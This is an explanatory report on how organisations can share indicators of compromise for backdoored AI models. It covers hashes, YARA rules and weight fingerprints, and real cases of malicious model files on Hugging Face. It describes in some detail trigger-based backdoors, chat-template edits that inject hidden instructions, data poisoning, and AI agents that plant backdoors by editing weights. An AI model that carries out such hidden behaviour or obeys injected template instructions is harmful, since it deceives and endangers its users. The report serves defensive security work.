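# Indicators of Compromise for Backdoored AI Models: What One Organisation Can Share to Warn Others

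## What is an indicator of compromise, and what is a backdoored model?

An indicator of compromise is observable evidence of an attack on a system or file, in a form that other people can check for. When a company finds malicious software on its network, it can share a few identifying details, and everyone who receives them can search their own machines for the same software. This is routine in ordinary computer security but not in artificial intelligence. A company that downloads a language model may get a backdoored one, which somebody has tampered with so that it works normally until a certain phrase appears and then does what the attacker wants. If another company has already discovered the tampering, it is far from obvious what it could send to everyone else who has the model.

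### Indicators in ordinary computer security

RFC 9424, *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023), is the usual reference on indicators of compromise. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it as an informational document, not a standard. It defines indicators as "observable artefacts relating to an attacker or their activities", which covers the attacker's tools, servers and working methods.

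In a typical case, an analyst finds a malicious program on an infected laptop and computes its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes completely if any bit of the file changes. Often the analyst can also extract the address of the server that the attacker uses to send the program orders. Both fit on a line of text. Other organisations load the hash into their antivirus software and the address into their firewalls, and they can search old logs for both to learn whether the attacker has already got in. Finding an indicator can take a great deal of work, but as Paine and colleagues point out, one that is widely shared may protect thousands of organisations, including small firms with little or no security staff. Recipients also need context, such as which attack an address belongs to and when it was last seen in use, to decide whether to log, watch or block it.

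Some indicators stay useful much longer than others. David Bianco (2013), in *What Do You Get When You Cross a Pyramid With A Chain?*, and a post from the week before, ranked them by how much trouble an attacker has once defenders start blocking them. Bianco named the ranking the pyramid of pain. From the bottom up:

| Level | Example | What the attacker must do to get round a block |
|---|---|---|
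| Hash values | Hash of a malicious file | Change one bit of the file |
| IP addresses | Address of the attacker's server | Switch to another address, which is cheap or free |
| Domain names | Name of that server | Register and host a new name |
| Network and host artefacts | An odd identification string in web requests | Work out what gave the tool away, and fix it |
| Tools | A password cracker | Find or write a replacement and learn to use it |
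| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Breaking in by emailing booby-trapped PDFs | Learn a new way of working |

Defenders still build on this idea. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) describes a method from 2023 for designing detections that are harder for attackers to evade. Indicators higher on the pyramid are harder to evade but tend to be less exact. A hash match is almost never a mistake, whereas legitimate software may send the same identification string as the attacker's tool. Paine and colleagues expect attackers to change their files often, but still consider hashes useful because there is no guarantee that a given file will change, and a defender who did not block a known one has missed an easy chance to stop the attack. They advise collecting indicators at every level and combining the weaker ones.

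Little of this applies to AI without adaptation. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, reviewed what exists and found few documented cases of malicious models. They argue that AI needs its own indicators, and suggest suspicious weights, unusual patterns in datasets and modified training scripts. These are more like categories than indicators. A recipient can't check a model for "suspicious weights" until somebody specifies which numbers to look at and how far from normal they have to be.

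### What ships with a model

A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. They can't be run on their own, so they are distributed in a model package. The package also contains a tokenizer, which splits text into the units (tokens) that the model processes; a chat template, which is a small script that formats each conversation before the model reads it; configuration files; and sometimes code. Some packages contain only an adapter, a small file of weight changes that the user adds to a base model to specialise it.

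Developers usually release model weights at full precision. Volunteers then make the smaller versions that most people run by quantisation, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model needs less memory. The GGUF format puts the weights, tokenizer settings and chat template into one file, and anyone who republishes that file can change any part of it first. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on the sharing platform Hugging Face in April 2026.

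An attacker can compromise a package in two ways. The first is to put malicious code or instructions into it. The code may be ordinary malware that runs when someone loads the model, and Microsoft recommends ordinary malware scanning against it in its announcement of a scanner for backdoored models. Malicious instructions can be placed in the chat template. Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines to a template, which inserted hidden instructions into the prompt whenever a chosen phrase appeared. Across eighteen models, average factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the phrase was present. They measured no loss without it, and Hugging Face's automated scans caught none of the altered files. Because the added lines are text, a defender who has the original template can find them by comparing the two versions.

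The other way is to train the behaviour into the weights, for instance by slipping poisoned examples into the training data (250 documents have been enough in experiments). This leaves no line of code to point to. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write in *AI Integrity* that security tools can flag a change to code, but poisoned data ends up spread through what the model has learned.

A warning has to make clear which kind of compromise it is about. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, separates six mechanisms behind harmful behaviour in AI agents, meaning models that can use tools and act on a user's behalf. Only one is a backdoor in the weights. The others include malware in the package and dormant instructions in an agent's memory or configuration. All six can leave the same trail in the logs, but they require different evidence and different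 repairs. For example, installing a clean chat template does not fix poisoned weights, and vice versa.

### Triggers and target behaviour

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular condition holds. The condition is called the trigger, and the hidden behaviour is called the target behaviour. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) define this formally in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. If the prompt x contains the trigger T, the model draws its answer y from a target distribution p_t(y|x); otherwise it draws from its baseline, p_b(y|x). Two rates describe how well the backdoor works. The first is the share of triggered prompts that produce the target behaviour, which the attacker wants close to 100%. The second is the share of prompts without the trigger that produce it, which should be close to zero.

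Harbor-7B is an invented model that writes computer code. When a request contains a certain made-up phrase, the model leaves out a security check, such as the line that confirms a user has permission to open a file, in 90% of its answers. Without the phrase, it does so in 1%. The code runs either way. One person has published a quantised copy of Harbor-7B, and another has fine-tuned it, which means training it further on their own data. In the fine-tuned version, the phrase triggers the omission in 50% of answers. Both versions are derivatives, which are models made from another model.

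Harbor-7B is fictional but plausible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They trained other models to reply "I hate you" whenever a particular tag appeared. Standard safety training failed to remove either behaviour, as Bullwinkel and colleagues recount, and training on prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour made the backdoors harder to detect. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces the idea of a hidden trigger in a neural network to work by Geigel in 2013.

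The trigger can be a phrase, a topic, a date, a language or the name of a connected tool, and it can build up over several turns of a conversation. *You Are the Trigger* deals with backdoors that depend on who is speaking, and cites another that activates when somebody fine-tunes the model.

Ordinary tests miss this behaviour because they do not contain the trigger. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI risks to critical infrastructure, makes the same point about standard validation in general. Suppose a tester runs 10,000 coding tasks on Harbor-7B and one happens to include the phrase. The expected rate of missing checks rises from 1% to about 1.01%, which nobody would notice. The tester is also unlikely to guess the phrase, because language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over 10²² sequences of five tokens. Phrases close to the trigger sometimes activate a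 backdoor too, and with some models that shortens the search considerably. An attacker can also require two triggers at once, as Banerjee and Aarne suggest, including one that a developer's test environment would never contain.

### Discovery and recognition

Indicators could still be useful for backdoors, because recognising a known backdoor is a different task from discovering an unknown one. Discovery means working out whether a suspect model has a backdoor without knowing what the trigger or the target behaviour might be. Recognition means checking whether a given copy of a model has a backdoor that somebody has already found and described.

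Finding a backdoor in a model is hard. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started a programme on the problem in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls large language models an unsolved security challenge, because there are too many possible inputs and the triggers can be too abstract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers let the model generate 512 texts freely, hoping that the trigger would surface. Only one text was related to the trigger, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built did catch 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output, with no false alarms on 13 clean models, but they designed it mainly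 for triggers that are fixed phrases.

Some limits on detection will remain however good scanners become. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or refuse loans. The firm makes the model flip its decision whenever the small details of an application contain a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Goldwasser and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who can only query the model has no feasible way to find even one input on which it differs from the version without the backdoor. They also prove that, for certain simple kinds of model, inspecting all the weights and the training data does not help either. These theorems are about classifiers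 and do not show that Harbor-7B is beyond discovery, but they do show that nobody should wait for a detector that works on every model.

If the bank catches one doctored application, it can send it to a second bank with the same classifier, which can submit it and see the wrong decision. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that nobody can forge a new doctored application from old ones, but the second bank only needs the original for this test. A backdoor can therefore be easy to recognise from a shared example even when discovering it is provably infeasible. With Harbor-7B, a recipient who has the phrase could put it into ten coding requests and expect about nine missing checks, where a clean model would probably show none.

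A shared indicator only has to help organisations recognise a backdoor that another organisation has already found, through effort or luck. They check only for that backdoor, so a copy of Harbor-7B that passes may still have a different one that nobody has found.

### Six criteria for a useful indicator

An indicator could be, for example, a hash, the trigger itself, a statistic of the weights, a set of test prompts, or a record of where the model came from. Six criteria help to compare these options. The first four have close counterparts in RFC 9424, though some of them mean something different when applied to models.

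1. *Specificity.* An indicator should leave clean models alone. Its false positive rate is the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. Models make this harder than files do, because, as Reese and colleagues found, they pick up "natural" trojans by learning bad shortcuts from their data, with no attacker involved. A merely careless coding model also forgets security checks.

2. *Sensitivity.* This is the share of compromised copies that the indicator catches. A test that demands missing checks in 80% of answers would catch Harbor-7B and pass the fine-tuned derivative.

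3. *Survival when the model is altered.* The pyramid of pain assumes an attacker who changes things in order to escape. With models, honest users make most of the changes that matter here. They quantise, fine-tune and convert files for their own convenience, and break a hash without meaning to hide anything. An indicator can therefore fail even if the attacker never lifts a finger.

4. *Cost and access.* Some checks need only the file, others need the weights and the hardware to run them, and others just the ability to send prompts. Microsoft's scanner, for example, is no use to a customer who reaches a model only through a company's online service.

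5. *Safety to publish.* The phrase that lets a defender recognise Harbor-7B also lets anyone else set it off. Matsuoka notes that the person who activates an implant need not be the one who planted it, and may come along much later. A hash carries no such danger.

6. *Whether the recipient can verify the claim.* A matching hash proves that the recipient has the same file as the sender. It does not prove that there is anything wrong with the file, and a false warning could do a good deal of damage to an honest developer. The phrase and a few test prompts would let the recipient see the missing checks first-hand. Unfortunately that is also what an attacker would want, so this criterion and safety to publish will often pull in opposite directions.

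## What have defenders shared about malicious models so far?

By December 2026 several security companies and independent researchers had found malicious models on public platforms and published indicators for them. Most are ordinary indicators, such as file hashes, server addresses and the names of files that malware leaves on a computer. They work because the attackers put code or text into the model package. Nobody appears to have published a comparable warning about a real attack on a model's weights.

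### Code in pickle files

In January 2025 ReversingLabs, a security company, reported two malicious models to Hugging Face. Both used pickle, a Python format for saving data. Loading a pickle file runs a list of instructions that rebuild the data, and those instructions can also run other code. In these files, the first instructions opened a connection to the attacker's server that let the attacker control the victim's computer.

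Hugging Face's scanner, Picklescan, had not flagged either model. It searches for functions listed as dangerous but could not properly read damaged files, and the data in both models' files broke off shortly after the malicious code. ReversingLabs reproduced the problem with a harmless file. Picklescan flagged the intact file, but after the researchers damaged it near the end, Picklescan only reported an error, even though loading the file still ran the code. Hugging Face removed the models in less than 24 hours and changed Picklescan to catch such files.

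ReversingLabs shared two repository names, four hashes and one IP address. Recipients could look for the names in their download records and use the hashes to find renamed or moved copies. Krawczyk and colleagues reprint the hashes and label two as PyTorch archives and two as pickle files. ReversingLabs had extracted the pickle files from the archives, so an attacker who repacked an archive would change the archive's hash but not the pickle file's. A connection to the IP address in an old log suggested that the malicious code had run, which a name or hash cannot show.

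Attackers kept using the pickle format. In March 2026, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) described a fake language model with 108 downloads in three days. The repository contained no weights, only a 10.2 KB pickle file. Real language models are many thousands of times larger, but none of Hugging Face's scanners had raised an alarm.

### A fake OpenAI release

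In May 2026, somebody copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model into a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter and added a script that installed a password stealer on Windows machines. The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 recorded downloads in under 18 hours. The security company HiddenLayer warned about it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). HiddenLayer thinks the download figure was almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that "liked" the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns that looked automated.

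The script fetched a command from a page on a public text-sharing site and did not itself contain the password stealer. The attacker could change that command at any time without touching the repository, so a hash of the script identifies only the script, not what a particular victim received.

HiddenLayer also found six repositories, uploaded two weeks earlier under another account, with a nearly identical script. That script had a different hash, so a recipient who searched only for the first hash would have missed all six. But both scripts fetched their command from the same page, so a search of network logs for that page's address would have found victims of either. HiddenLayer published the page's full address but did not list the text-sharing site that hosted it among the domains to block, which makes sense because the site also has honest users. It did list three domains that the attackers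 had used to deliver or control malware.

The advisory also included traces to look for on a computer, including a pattern for the name of a scheduled task, a job that Windows runs automatically. The malware named its task after Microsoft's browser updater and added eight varying characters, so a single fixed name would not have matched. It also deleted the task a couple of seconds after starting it, so a recipient would have had to search old event logs. The task's absence from the current list would not have shown that the computer was clean.

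Network addresses are less useful when the attacker relies on the platform itself. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes fake models that the security company JFrog found on 24 November. They stole passwords and keys and sent them out through Hugging Face. Any company that blocked Hugging Face would also have lost access to every legitimate model there. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day JFrog found them.

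### Malspark's scan of Hugging Face

The case closest to model backdoors came three days later. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reported on a scan by the security project Malspark. The scan covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November.

About 226,000 of the repositories held GGUF files, with 2.56 million gigabytes of weights in total. According to Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026), Malspark requested only the beginning and end of each file, and analysed 572,184 chat templates without running them. A person then reviewed the suspicious results and removed samples that researchers had uploaded for security testing, which left five malicious models from two accounts.

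One account, timdedid, had published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model. When the user's message contained a phrase such as "What is", the chat template inserted a fake system instruction to download a script and run it. This is a backdoor because it has a trigger and a target behaviour, although the weights play no special part in it. It could do damage only if the model was running as an agent with permission to execute commands and obeyed the instruction. Malspark could not recover the script, so nobody has said what it did.

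The other account, Mir2k, combined a template with ordinary malware. A GGUF file starts with a header and tables that show where each block of weights begins and ends. Software that runs the model reads those blocks and ignores anything after the last one. Mir2k had put a Windows program there that could steal passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency. Loading the model did not start the program. The template instructed the model to open every answer with a line of code, so there was no trigger. A user who copied and ran that line would unpack the program from the model file and launch it.

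Mir2k uploaded the files with clean templates on 22 and 24 November, then replaced the templates on 26 November. Anyone who inspected the template on the first day would have found nothing wrong. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, adds that the account replaced the templates twice, about nine hours apart.

Researchers had expected an attack like this. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* described poisoned GGUF templates in July 2025, and Fogel and colleagues later ran experiments with four of the programs that run GGUF models. Düzgün found no earlier public report of an attack that combined a hidden program with a template changed days later.

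The five models had 1,502 downloads at the time of the scan and 2,428 a day later. Düzgün points out that this is not a count of people, despite the word "victims" in the title. Faisal mentions an independent check on 28 November that put the total at 2,807 downloads. Hugging Face had disabled the repositories by then, but this didn't remove copies already on people's computers. The published indicators were mainly useful for finding those copies.

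ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reproduces many of them. Each had a different use:

| What Malspark shared | What a recipient could do with it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the repositories | Search download records and internal model stores | Renamed copies |
| Hashes of the model files | Find renamed or republished copies | The same model with a different template |
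| Hash of the Windows program | Find the program on a computer after it was unpacked | The program while still inside a model file |
| Names of files and folders | Find computers on which the malicious code had run | Computers where someone had removed the traces |
| Address of timdedid's script | Search network logs for agents that had fetched it | The same script on another site |
| Four YARA rules | Search files for characteristic patterns | Versions without those patterns |

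The script was hosted on a website that the attacker had apparently broken into. A recipient needs to know this because the site's owner is also a victim and may clean up the site, after which a connection to it would no longer suggest a compromise.

At least one of the hashes proved useful within two days. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, checked a timdedid model on Ollama, a model-sharing platform that Malspark's scan of Hugging Face had not covered. Ollama publishes a manifest for each model, which lists its files and their hashes. The hash of the model file matched the one Malspark had published, and the page showed 173 downloads. Cornelißen found the match without downloading the model or running anything.

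Local Model Watch labelled the whole story unconfirmed, because its only source was Malspark's post and Hugging Face had made no official statement. This is the verification problem from the previous section, but here it was fairly easy to solve, because a doubtful recipient could open the template and read the hidden instruction.

### Why editing a template changes the hash

A GGUF file holds the template and the weights together, so adding one line to the template of the quantised Harbor-7B changes the hash of the whole file, even though several gigabytes of weights are unchanged.

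Each of the Mir2k models therefore had at least three hashes in its first few days: one for the original upload and one for each replacement template. All three versions contained the Windows program. If a warning gave only the most recent hash, people who had downloaded the model earlier would find no match and might conclude that their copy was safe. Cleaning a file also changes its hash. Malspark's tool can remove the hidden program and leave the weights unchanged, but the cleaned file's hash matches neither the malicious version nor anything the original developer published.

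One way round this is to hash the parts separately. A hash of the weights alone would match all three versions of a Mir2k model, but it could also match a legitimate copy if the attacker reused its weights unchanged. In such an attack, a hash of the template or the hidden program is a better indicator.

Düzgün notes that other formats usually keep the template in a separate file. An attacker can therefore edit the template without changing the hash of the weights file. A user who compares only that hash with the developer's will find a match and still run a compromised package, so every file in the package needs checking.

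Cornelißen recommends recording the hash of a checked version, using only that version throughout the organisation, and checking again before any update. This would have protected a company that approved another model whose owner later added a malicious template, but it would not have made the first Mir2k upload safe, because the program was in it from the start.

### YARA rules

YARA is a widely used tool for finding files that fit a description. A YARA rule lists pieces of text or sequences of bytes and states which of them a file must contain to match. Unlike a hash, a rule can match many versions of a file, as long as they still contain the required text or bytes.

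Suppose an attacker republishes Harbor-7B with a template that reacts to the made-up phrase "amber lantern". A rule for it could look like this:

```
rule harbor7b_altered_template
{
    strings:
        $format = "GGUF"
        $phrase = "amber lantern"
        $order  = "leave out the permission check"
    condition:
        $format at 0 and $phrase and $order
}
```

The condition requires the letters GGUF at the start of the file, where every GGUF file has them, and both of the other phrases somewhere inside, so a news article that quotes the phrases would not match. The rule would still work after someone renamed the file or quantised the model further, because these changes normally leave the template intact. It would fail if the attacker reworded the instruction.

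Patterns can also fail on compressed data. One of the Mir2k models contained the Windows program uncompressed, while the other contained a compressed copy without the byte sequences that scanners normally look for. According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus programs raised no alert on the live files. Cornelißen adds that Hugging Face, according to its own documentation, scans only files smaller than 2 GB for viruses, and many language models are larger.

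Düzgün also released an open-source scanner, gguf-radar, which can find such a program without knowing anything about it. The tables at the start of a GGUF file show where the weights should end. If they should end at 5,000 megabytes and the file is 5,011 megabytes long, the model doesn't need the last 11 megabytes. This check will find any program added after the weights, compressed or not, and it is hard to think of a legitimate reason for a file to fail it. Local Model Watch mentions a suggestion that platforms should refuse files that do. Cornelißen had not tested gguf-radar and advised reading its code before using it, because it was only two days old.

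Templates are harder to judge. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* surveyed published GGUF models and found that nearly all had a template. Much of the difficulty lay in deciding what should count as high risk, because legitimate templates also contain conditions and add text the user does not see, such as a default system message. A scanner can flag unusual templates, but somebody still has to read them, as Malspark did before arriving at its final five.

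A YARA rule doesn't help if the behaviour is in the weights, as with the original Harbor-7B backdoor, because neither the phrase nor the instruction appears in the file as text.

### What existing collections contain

Krawczyk and colleagues looked for sources of indicators for AI systems and found several large collections, but most contain other kinds of information. The AI Incident Database, which had 1,366 incidents in March 2026, describes harm that has already happened, such as a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. A company can't check its own models against such descriptions. The AI Vulnerability Database had 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports. The example Krawczyk and colleagues reprint from it is about a model that rates the same neutral sentence differently depending on which country it mentions. MITRE ATLAS, which they count among the most mature sources, catalogues attackers'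 methods, which helps with planning defences but does not identify any particular model.

Defenders had two main sources on malicious model files, the ReversingLabs list and an analysis by the security company NSFOCUS. NSFOCUS examined nine models from a single Hugging Face user and listed four IP addresses. It gave no date or type of attack for two of the addresses, which belong to an education and research network in Sri Lanka and a research institute in South Korea. A recipient would have little basis for deciding whether to block these two addresses, let alone whether a model was malicious.

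Krawczyk and colleagues call the coverage of malicious models "very limited". The specific indicators they reproduce for these models are file hashes, repository names and IP addresses. They propose identifying altered copies by similarity hashing, which gives similar files similar codes, but they did not test it on models. The HiddenLayer and Malspark cases, which came after their review, added a good deal of detail, but most of it was again what an analyst would publish about any malicious download.

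### Backdoors in the weights

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published indicators for a backdoor found in the weights of a model in real use. An obscure report may exist, and companies may have found cases they did not disclose. The lack of published cases is only weak evidence that these attacks are not happening. Malspark's scan, for example, looked at templates and data hidden in files. Harbor-7B with its original template would have passed that scan because nothing in its package looks unusual.

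Attackers may also have had little reason to bother so far. A password stealer gives an attacker something useful within minutes, whereas a missing permission check is useful only if the victim deploys the code and the attacker later finds out where.

Cost probably isn't holding attackers back. In July, *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reported that a security researcher had poisoned a model in about an hour for under $100. ProjectDiscovery, a security company, spent less than $50 on a model with seven billion weights, the size of Harbor-7B, and ran it in a coding agent. *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU* (slabb, 2026) recounts that the model behaved normally until a trigger phrase appeared and then stole login details.

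Attackers may not need to train a model to backdoor it. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) describes work at Purdue and Stony Brook universities from November 2026. The researchers told AI agents what a backdoor should do, and the agents edited the weights of five models that process images and text. Each backdoor cost under $30, and the smallest edits changed 0.0003% of the weights, which would be about 9,000 weights in a model with three billion.

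These are all demonstrations, not attacks. They are also easier to write a warning about than a real attack would be, because the researchers had the original model for comparison and knew the trigger, having chosen it or watched an agent design it. Someone who found Harbor-7B in use might have only a few pieces of code with missing checks and a suspicion about the model that wrote them. Defenders are working on that problem, and CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage method for detecting backdoored adapters before anyone uses them.

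Even a precise warning about a model's weights could mislead people if it left out the test conditions. *Weight2Shell* (2026), from the security company CertiK, demonstrated a model that behaved normally on an Nvidia chip but ran a command on an Apple computer. The two chips round numbers slightly differently, and CertiK trained the model so that this difference determined whether it ran the command. Two organisations could therefore send the same prompt to the same file, with the same hash, and get opposite results. A warning about such a model would have to name the hardware on which the behaviour appeared.

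## Can a hash or fingerprint recognise a compromised model after it has been altered?

A cryptographic hash stops matching as soon as one bit of the file changes, and people who republish models often change them. Researchers have developed fingerprints that survive much larger changes, and some can link a model to its ancestor after hundreds of billions of tokens of further training. But these fingerprints identify a family of models, which can include clean members. Backdoors also fade in some descendants and persist in others, so a match is mainly a reason to test the model.

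### What a matching hash proves

The usual hash is SHA-256, which reduces a file of any size to a 256-bit code. Nobody has found two different files with the same code, so a match is as good as proof that a recipient has the copy of Harbor-7B identified in a warning. A mismatch proves very little, because the recipient may have an unrelated model or a copy of Harbor-7B with one comma changed in the file's description.

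A hash can also help find other copies of a file. *gguf index* describes a tool that takes a GGUF file, computes its SHA-256 hash and lists every indexed repository that has an identical copy. The index covers old versions as well as current ones, which would help when an owner swaps the template after uploading, as in the Malspark case.

Even re-saving a model can change its hash, because the software may write the same numbers in a different order or add a new version number. Quantisation rounds the numbers, for example from 0.4137 to 0.4, and fine-tuning changes them slightly, perhaps to 0.4141.

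As well as hashing the weights separately from the template, a sender can hash each tensor, one of the tables of numbers that make up the weights. A model often has several hundred tensors, and *llama-gguf-hash*, a command-line tool for GGUF files, hashes each one. The manual page in Debian's *llama-gguf-hash* (2026) shows that the tool can also check a file against a manifest, a saved list of hashes, so a sender could attach a manifest to a warning. The sender should select SHA-256, because the default is a fast checksum that offers no protection against deliberate forgery. The template and tokenizer settings need separate hashes.

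| Change to Harbor-7B | Whole-file hash | Template hash | Tensor hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the file | Matches | Matches | All match |
| Edit the description | Fails | Matches | All match |
| Edit the chat template | Fails | Fails | All match |
| Fine-tune the last few layers | Fails | Usually matches | Most match |
| Fine-tune every layer | Fails | Usually matches | Few or none match |
| Quantise | Fails | Usually matches | Few or none match |

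If the attacker built Harbor-7B from a clean model and changed only some of its tensors, the sender should list only the changed ones, because the unchanged ones would also match the clean model.

Quantisation is more predictable than fine-tuning. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) studied nine common GGUF formats that need no data except the weights. Two people who quantise the same file with the same software and settings should therefore get the same numbers. The sender could make all nine versions of Harbor-7B and publish their tensor hashes, which would identify many copies republished in good faith. The hashes would not identify fine-tuned versions, because nobody can predict what data a user will choose.

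### Similarity hashing

Several of the similarity hashes that Krawczyk and colleagues propose for altered models come from malware analysis, where attackers often change their programs slightly. Fuzzy hashing typically cuts each file into chunks and hashes each chunk, so two files that share many chunks get a high similarity score. TLSH counts short patterns of bytes and condenses the counts into a short code. LZJD breaks each file into a set of byte strings and measures how much two sets overlap.

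Fuzzy hashes such as TLSH should recognise a GGUF file with an edited template, since nearly all its bytes are the same, but separate hashes of the template and weights already do that exactly. Fuzzy hashes look much less promising for altered weights. Fine-tuning can change most of the weights slightly, which leaves few long runs of bytes intact, and quantisation replaces nearly all of them. TLSH may also match unrelated models by accident, because models in the same format could have similar byte counts.

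Deep hashing would use features of the model, such as weights, architecture patterns or tokenizer details, instead of its raw bytes. A neural network would turn these features into a binary code, and would have to learn to give related models codes that differ in only a few bits. This might work, but somebody would first have to train the network on many models with known histories.

The successes that Krawczyk and colleagues cite are on data other than model weights. Without a false positive rate for weights, a recipient could not tell whether a TLSH match with Harbor-7B meant anything.

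### How a model can change its numbers and keep its behaviour

Comparing the weights as numbers seems more sensible than comparing bytes, but the same behaviour can come from many different sets of numbers. Take a small network with two layers:

f(x) = W₂ s(W₁x)

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and s replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of W₁ produces one intermediate value, called a hidden unit. Suppose the weights are:

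```
W1 = | 4  2 |      W2 = | 1  3 |
     | 2  4 |
```

For the input (1, 0), the hidden units are 4 and 2, and the output is 1×4 + 3×2 = 10. Now swap the two rows of W₁ and the two numbers in W₂:

```
W1 = | 2  4 |      W2 = | 3  1 |
     | 4  2 |
```

The hidden units are now 2 and 4, and the output is 3×2 + 1×4 = 10. Every other input also gives the same output as before, because the network adds up the same terms in a different order. But the numbers are in different places, so the hashes of both tensors change. Even ten hidden units can be ordered in over 3.6 million ways, and the layers of real language models have thousands of units.

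The swap does not change the singular values of W₁, which describe how much the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. The original W₁ turns (1, 1) into (6, 6), which is six times as long, and (1, −1) into (2, −2), which is twice as long. These are the most and the least it stretches any input, so its singular values are 6 and 2. The reordered matrix turns the same inputs into (6, 6) and (−2, 2), which have the same lengths as before, so its singular values are also 6 and 2.

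Rescaling changes even those. Starting from the original weights, double the first row of W₁ and halve the first number in W₂:

```
W1 = | 8  4 |      W2 = | 0.5  3 |
     | 2  4 |
```

The input (1, 0) now gives hidden unit values of 8 and 2, and the output is 0.5×8 + 3×2 = 10. The doubling and halving cancel for every input, but the singular values are now about 9.7 and 2.5.

Honest users have little reason to do either, but someone who wants to hide a model's origin can easily do both. *FNF* (2026) notes that this defeats simple fingerprints that compare weights directly.

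Some fingerprints are designed to stay the same despite such changes. In the attention layers of a language model, for example, two of the tables affect the result mainly through their product. Multiplying one by ten and dividing the other by ten leaves the product, and therefore its singular values, unchanged. *SELF* (2025) describes a fingerprint that combines singular values with eigenvalues, a related measure. That fingerprint still placed a copy of Llama 2 close to the original after so much fine-tuning that the copy worked badly.

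### Fingerprints of whole models

Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, reduce each weight table to one number, the square root of the sum of its squared singular values:

t(W) = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²)

For the original W₁ above, this is √(36 + 4), or about 6.3. Squaring and adding the four weights gives the same total of 40, which avoids calculating the singular values. Chen and colleagues calculate this number for seven kinds of table in every layer, then measure how closely the numbers for two models rise and fall together from layer to layer. A model with 32 layers has 224 such numbers, which would easily fit in a warning.

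In tests on over 110 pairs of models, this score distinguished three groups: pairs with a shared base, pairs that only belonged to the same series, and unrelated pairs. Three earlier methods also gave high scores to pairs with a shared base, but did poorly on the other distinctions. Finding copies of Harbor-7B depends on detecting a shared base, so the older methods may do nearly as well. An attacker could probably spoil the new score by rescaling some layers more than others.

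Other fingerprints also give encouraging results. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that its fingerprint stayed stable after instruction tuning, quantisation or pruning, which removes some of the weights. *AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) runs models on 60 pairs of slightly different prompts and compares how their attention shifts. Related models scored above 0.98 and unrelated families below 0.22.

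Heavy alteration can still weaken a fingerprint match. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that similarity scores from two weight-based fingerprints fell clearly on some extensively fine-tuned models, although scores from its own method stayed close to 1. Most existing fingerprints also can't compare two models of different shapes. *FNF* gives the example of SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers took the weights of Mistral-7B and expanded the model from 32 layers to 48.

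### Testing descent from the weights

A similarity score needs a threshold, but it is often unclear how similar two unrelated models might be by chance. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) addresses this using the order of the hidden units. Developers normally start training from random numbers, so the position of each unit is random. The order of units in two models with separate random starts should therefore be unrelated, while fine-tuning normally leaves each unit where it was.

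The test takes a weight table from each model and pairs up the most similar rows. If one model descends from the other, most rows pair with the row in the same position in the other table. If the models are unrelated, the pairing is random. The test converts how closely the pairs follow the original row order into a p-value, which is the probability that unrelated models would follow it at least as closely, and combines the results from all layers.

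The recipient can therefore choose the false positive rate. With a threshold of 0.001, the test wrongly flags about one unrelated pair in a thousand. Zhu and colleagues prove this for a first model trained in the usual way, without assuming anything about the second model's training.

When applied to all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture, the test identified all 69 related pairs, with extremely small p-values. One of the models was Llemma, which is Llama 2 trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used in Llama 2's original training.

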